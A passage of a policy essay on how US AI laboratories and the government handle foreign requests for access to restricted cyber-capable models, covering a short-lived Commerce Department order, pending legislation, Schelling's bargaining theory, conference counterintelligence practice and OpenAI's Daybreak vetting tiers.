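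Others suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The company had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. To the extent that it was an attack, the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would treat foreign access to models from a company it liked.

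### GPT-5.6 Sol and the choice of customers

On the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers and postponed its planned full public launch for some weeks. The restriction was a milder version of the same treatment. No public order required the delay, though OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request.

According to CNA, Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". He had sales at stake, but the distinction is sound. A safety test can establish what a model will do for a determined attacker, and the result doesn't depend on who gets access first. Picking customers requires judgements about people and companies, and officials can use that power to reward their friends.

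Still, intelligence agencies are more likely than OpenAI's sales staff to know, for example, that a consultancy in Singapore is a front for a foreign ministry. The government could warn the company about such customers, or veto particular applicants for stated reasons, and leave the rest of the list to the company. That would meet much of Altman's objection, but the company's staff would keep most of the discretion that gives foreign governments a reason to approach them.

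### Eighteen days as a trial

The episode lasted 18 days but tested the refusal of foreigners only during the last four. For the first 14 days, Anthropic's American customers had no access either. Between 26 and 30 June, the order separated approved Americans from everyone else, but only for Mythos 5. After the legal bar ended, foreign partners still waited while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

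The order did not last long enough to show whether a lasting bar would discourage informal requests. A ministry that wanted Mythos had no time to give up, change its approach or recruit an employee. The order was also too short to test Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, because such a test would take years.

The trial is better evidence about harm and compliance. Within hours of receiving one letter, the company took a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline, while arguing that the decision was wrong. Allied defenders lost a tool they had only just received, and ENISA's negotiations became harder. Both happened within days, so a longer order of the same breadth would very probably have made them worse.

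### The law in December 2026

No published US rule now bars foreigners in general from using an AI model. The closest thing to a successor is a BIS rule on advanced chips, in force since 19 November. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to receive such chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even if they only use it remotely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers computing power rented to a customer who then provides AI models to a Chinese company. The rule could therefore affect a reseller abroad if its data centre passed the threshold. It does not appear to cover a Chinese user who queries Claude on a server in Texas.

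The same rule removed the export classification for model weights, which give the most complete form of access to a model. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS can still send a letter about a particular model. The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS may regulate remote access without the law it had asked Congress to pass.

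For models, the administration relies on an executive order of 2 June, issued before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks.

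The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally's access could therefore depend on a document that the ally has never seen. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary and deals mostly with safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

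Most of the bills in Congress concern whether a company may release a model at all, not which foreigners may use it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a model shut down if it endangered lives or the economy. A Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, stalled before the November elections. Anthropic told California's governor in October that it prefers a version in which the government must persuade a judge before blocking a model (CNA).

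Any of these would let officials stop a dangerous model without falsely presenting foreigners as the problem. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Until one passes, the Commerce Department can send another letter like the one of 12 June without having to warn the customers who would lose access.

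## How a laboratory can refuse a request

While the law remains unsettled, laboratories have to do most of the refusing themselves. Refusing will be easier if the person who answers the request has no power to grant it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, explains why negotiators can gain by limiting their own ability to concede.

In one of his examples, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he does. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

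An agent with fixed instructions can have the same effect. If a board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller can't get a higher price by persuading the agent. Schelling also mentions trucks with a sign reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", which gives a robber little reason to threaten the driver. A laboratory can similarly withhold from its engineers the power to grant access to a restricted model, so that an engineer who is asked for access over dinner can't agree, even if he likes the person asking.

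This matters only if the laboratory might be tempted to agree. Schelling was writing about cases in which both sides prefer a deal to no deal, and each knows that the other could give way. A company that would gain nothing from an applicant can simply say no. A laboratory is more likely to be tempted when the applicant is also an investor or a large customer, or when an employee doesn't want to seem rude.

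The applicant also has to know about the rule, because a secret one reduces the laboratory's flexibility without giving anyone a reason to stop asking. Anthropic's public ownership rule can therefore discourage requests, but its unpublished criteria for allied governments can't. A public rule also puts the company's reputation at stake, because an exception for one government would bring demands from others. Those governments would have to learn of the exception first, so an applicant who wants one has a good reason to ask in private.

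### What a request is worth

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a fixed rule might achieve. Suppose a government loses 2 in staff time and possible embarrassment by making a request, and access is worth 100 to it. If *p* is the chance that the laboratory agrees, the expected gain from asking is 100*p* − 2, so asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%.

If the laboratory's staff have discretion and say yes 10% of the time, the government's expected gain from asking is 8, so it asks. Under a fixed rule, the chance of a yes might be 1%, since companies sometimes break their own rules. The government would then expect to lose 1 by asking, so it does not ask.

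Giving employees discretion also gives governments more reason to press them. If access is worth 100 to a government and it has a 10% chance of getting it, the government could spend up to 10 on the request before expecting a loss. That might cover a few dinners and a consultancy fee, and the extra spending might improve its chances. With a 1% chance it could spend only 1, and charming an employee who can't bend the rule would not help.

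However, a government can learn something from a refusal. An employee may let slip that Washington objects, or that the company will have more computing power by spring. If such information is worth 3, the government gains 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 by asking under the fixed rule, so it asks even though it expects a refusal. The rule deters the request only if the information is worth less than 1.

A refused government can also try another route, such as a reseller. Suppose a government values filtered access at 40, has a 20% chance of getting it from a reseller, and loses 5 by trying, for an expected gain of 3. If staff had discretion, all of 100 such governments would ask the laboratory and 10 would get full access. The other 90 would go to resellers, where 18 would succeed. Under the fixed rule, none would ask the laboratory, all 100 would go to resellers, and 20 would succeed. The rule would therefore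 prevent 10 grants of full access and add 2 cases of filtered access.

That is a good trade on these numbers, and most of the governments that use resellers under the rule would eventually have used them without it. But the laboratory would no longer hear from any of these governments, and would learn of their interest only by finding their false accounts.

### How applicants get around a rule

In Schelling's house example, the seller can pay the person who holds the bet a modest sum to cancel it. The commitment moves the bargaining to someone else, which helps only if that person is harder to reach or less willing to give way. Japan took its request for Mythos to the US Treasury. A laboratory that answers "Washington won't let us" may be telling the truth, but its answer also shows the applicant whom to ask next.

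An applicant can also argue that the rule does not cover its case. A ministry might propose a "joint evaluation" instead of access, or request an account for a university that it funds but does not own. Schelling called this casuistry, and noted that it is most useful when the other side already wants to concede and needs an excuse. A laboratory can make this argument harder to use by defining access in writing, so that an evaluation in which the ministry types the questions counts as query access, whatever the ministry calls it.

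Firmness can also hurt the laboratory. If a minister has told voters that the country must have a model, and the company has publicly promised never to supply it, neither can easily accept a supervised trial that would suit both. Fixed rules are therefore best kept for the few things a laboratory is sure it will never do, such as giving the model's weights to a rival state.

Many rules are only partly credible. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies negotiators who try to commit in advance but may later turn out to be free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit falls towards zero, the outcome approaches that of ordinary bargaining. A laboratory known to make quiet exceptions should expect governments to treat its rule as an opening offer.

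Schelling's remarks on agendas apply to talks with investors. A threat or favour in one negotiation can affect another only if somebody can link the two, and a negotiator with no instructions on the other subject can't do so. Besides the usual investment safeguards, a laboratory could therefore bar the staff who negotiate with a state fund from discussing model access. The bar would also have to cover the chief executive, whom the fund could otherwise approach directly.

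### An approach at a conference

Official guidance covers much of what a laboratory should do when somebody asks for a restricted model at a conference, although the agencies wrote it for other readers. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has a checklist for defence contractors whose staff attend trade shows and conferences. The National Protective Security Authority's *Trusted Research Countries and Conferences* (2024) is for British academics. *Secure Innovation*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is for technology start-ups. It is the American edition of advice from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

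| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Brief staff before the event | Official guidance (DCSA, National Protective Security Authority) |
| Send nobody who can grant access | Inference from Schelling's argument |
| Give a standard answer | Official guidance for a polite, firm refusal; inference for fixed wording |
| Write a record the same day | Official guidance to keep records; inference for the deadline |
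| Tell security staff, and sometimes the government | Official guidance; inference for when to involve the government |
| Have a separate body decide on written criteria | Partly documented practice at OpenAI; inference for independence from sales |
| Send later requests to one official address | Documented practice at OpenAI for government applications; inference for forwarding messages |

Suppose an engineer from a laboratory speaks at a conference in Geneva, and a researcher from a foreign institute asks her over coffee whether the institute could use the laboratory's restricted model.

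Before an employee attends an event, the laboratory should tell her which facts about the model are public and whom to call if something odd happens. Otherwise, she has to decide on the spot whether details such as the size of the testing team are secret. The laboratory should also find out who is organising and paying for the event. According to ExecutiveGov, US counterintelligence officials recommend this check to start-ups that enter international pitch competitions.

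A laboratory can easily send an engineer who can't grant access, but everyone will assume that its chief executive can. Senior people are often the ones worth talking to about safety, so keeping them out of meetings with foreign officials would be a poor solution. The laboratory could instead require a separate body to approve every grant of access, including any that the chief executive wants, and publish that requirement.

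The engineer then says, in the same words any colleague would use, that she doesn't decide on access and can't discuss it, and that the company takes applications at a published address. The fixed wording limits what the institute can learn. It could infer from "not yet" that a date exists, and from "we'd love to, but the lawyers are nervous" that pressure might work. She should give a British official the same answer, so that it reveals nothing about how the company regards the person asking.

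That evening she writes down who asked, whom he claimed to represent, what he said, what kind of access he meant and whether he offered anything, because a week later she may remember "could we try it?" as "they wanted the model". The public still does not know what kind of access the representative in Singapore had in mind, but with a note like this, the company at least would know. One reason to send two people to a sensitive meeting is that the second can correct the first's note. Another is Schelling's observation that assigning police officers in random pairs limits bribery and protects them from threats.

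Many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An employee who reports a request for access and names the speaker to the company's security department could break that rule. The company should tell the organisers beforehand that its staff report such requests, even if it loses an occasional invitation as a result.

The security staff can compare her note with others and watch for further contact. DCSA advises companies to have employees report contacts after an event as well, since a harmless question in Geneva may lead to a well-paid consultancy offer in June. ODNI recommends deciding in advance which incidents go to senior staff, and not blaming employees who report them. The company could reasonably tell the government if someone offers money, requests technical secrets or approaches an employee privately after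 the refusal. It could keep a record of a single open question in its own files. It should apply the same threshold to a Chinese institute, a Gulf fund and a French bank, or the government will get a distorted picture of who is asking.

If the institute applies, people who were not in Geneva should decide on the application. They should also be independent of the sales department, because reviewers whose bonuses depend on revenue would face the same temptation as the sales staff. In its published procedure, OpenAI includes an internal review but does not say who the reviewers are or whom they answer to.

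A single address for later requests is useful because a persistent applicant will try several employees and needs only one to help. If the employees all forward the messages to that address, the security staff can see that the institute is running a campaign.

### How OpenAI vets applicants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run vetting programmes, and OpenAI has published much of what happens after someone applies for its restricted security models. Its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak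 by early September.

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions, and they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Governments have their own application route. On OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, applicants must state whether they are a government body or working for one, so a ministry's contractor that answers honestly can't pass as an ordinary business.

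The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0% of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. A government with Blue access gets useful help reviewing code, but little help with the tasks an attacker would value most.

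OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how OpenAI vets companies. The applicant fills in a form, and the identity-checking firm Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then checks whether the applicant is suitable and decides which tier it may use. OpenAI's stated factors include identity, intended use, "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. "Risk considerations" is vague enough to cover ownership, nationality or the US government's opinion, so a refused ministry may not learn what counted against it.

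Buying other products from OpenAI does not guarantee a Red account. This rule helps when a customer such as Abu Dhabi's oil company has several contracts with the laboratory, because a sales representative can truthfully cite it when refusing to include a Red account in a deal.

Approved customers may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into a product for others. OpenAI backs these rules with technical limits. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an organisation manage its employees' logins centrally. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from pre-approved internet addresses. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, so someone who buys a stolen password can't log in without the key. An approved user could still run searches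 for a friend.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as it stood in August, sets extra conditions for governments. They may use the models only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, and not for offensive operations. This is hard to enforce because OpenAI can see what an agency asks the models but not what it does with a vulnerability it finds.

Under the same addendum, OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Giving false information on the form is a material breach, and so is failing to report a change to that information, which could include a change of owner. The addendum contains no appeal, which matters when OpenAI makes a mistake. Some users lost access to Daybreak Blue through what OpenAI called its own error, and had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

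OpenAI does not expect its checks to stop all misuse. In Schelling's terms, the company has committed itself to a procedure but kept its discretion over most decisions. That is reasonable for hospitals and allied agencies, whose cases differ. But a laboratory still needs a fixed rule for applicants it will never admit, or they will keep trying to find out what the reviewers want.

### What a laboratory can offer instead

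A laboratory can give a refused government some of the benefits of a model without letting it use the model. The simplest way is to report vulnerabilities to the makers of widely used software. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It reported them to Google, which has fixed at least one. Chrome users in countries without access to the model get that fix too.

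Tested patches are more useful than vulnerability reports, which are of limited use if nobody has time to act on them. OpenAI found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, and somebody has to write and test a repair for each. Patches are also safer to share than reports, but users have to install them quickly because an attacker can find the fault by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

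An approved agency can do this work for countries that have no access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used its models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer released fixes. ENISA found four in software used by EU institutions. A wider European review of 27 software projects used models from OpenAI and others, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible faults they assessed. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its product, but the repairs help anyone who runs the software.

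Shared test results would help a government that mainly wants to know how worried to be. A report like those from Britain's AISI lets a central bank judge how quickly its defences need to improve, without showing it how to attack anyone.

Supervised trials give a government the most and carry the most risk. The laboratory's staff could run the model on the laboratory's machines while the government's experts set tasks and watch. With an untrusted government, the staff should use only a test network the laboratory has built, so that the visitors can't rehearse an attack on a real one. The trial would show the visitors what the model can do but would not secure any of their systems. No laboratory is known to have offered such a trial to a government it had refused.

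Substitutes can also undo the benefit of a fixed rule if a government gets them only by asking. In the model above, suppose every refused applicant receives a substitute worth 10. Under the fixed rule, a government that asks then gains 1 + 9.9 − 2 = 8.9 on average, more than the 8 it gained when staff had discretion. Laboratories should therefore publish patches and test results for everyone, and decide in advance who qualifies for a trial.

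### Should companies conduct foreign policy?

Refusing a government looks like diplomacy, and nobody elected the people who run the laboratories. Granting access can look even more like diplomacy. OpenAI has made offers that a state would call foreign aid. In September it offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak, and announced this with a Ukrainian consul general on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. It has also promised $1 billion in credit for its security products to water companies, local banks and similar organisations, starting in the United States and later in "partner countries".

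A company's power to withdraw access is more worrying. NATO has used OpenAI's models to help protect its networks, processing up to 300 billion tokens a month. Its contract is not public and may protect it better than the standard terms would. But if the company could end that access at its sole discretion, its managers would have the kind of influence over a military alliance that governments normally have.

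The alternatives have problems too. Selling to everyone would also affect the balance between states, since it would supply Russia's hackers as well as Ukraine's defenders. Leaving every decision to the home government would let officials pick customers, and the June 2026 order showed how badly they can use that power. Companies in other industries routinely refuse customers, and the law generally lets them be more cautious than the state requires.

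It would be reasonable for elected governments to decide which states are adversaries, and for laboratories to judge whether a particular applicant can keep an account secure. A laboratory should publish its criteria and give reasons when it refuses. The objection that laboratories are unelected is a good argument against private decisions by a chief executive, but a much weaker argument for granting an applicant access, because an unelected laboratory would be making that decision too.

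### Does refusal speed up rival models?

A government that can't buy a model has more reason to build one. Its companies also gain customers who would otherwise have used the American product, and they can spend the revenue on better models. If these effects are strong enough, a laboratory that refuses gains a few months of safety but loses influence over the country for years.

Access would probably speed up China's development as well, because Chinese laboratories could distil the model. China was also pursuing self-reliance in technology long before Mythos, and one more refusal adds little to a policy with so much support. A Chinese ministry with an account would know that Washington could close it overnight, so the ministry would still want a domestic model.

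The objection is stronger for allies. Most would probably be content to rely on American models if the supply were dependable, and they have less money to spend on alternatives. South Korea sought both Mythos and a home-grown model, which suggests that a country with access may still want independence. An unexplained refusal or a sudden cut-off gives supporters of a national model their best argument.

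Nobody seems to have measured how much any refusal has changed spending on rival models, and the effect would be difficult to separate from that of chip controls. Refusing also helps only temporarily, since other developers catch up. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software, so a laboratory that refuses access and also withholds patches would lose much of the benefit of refusing.
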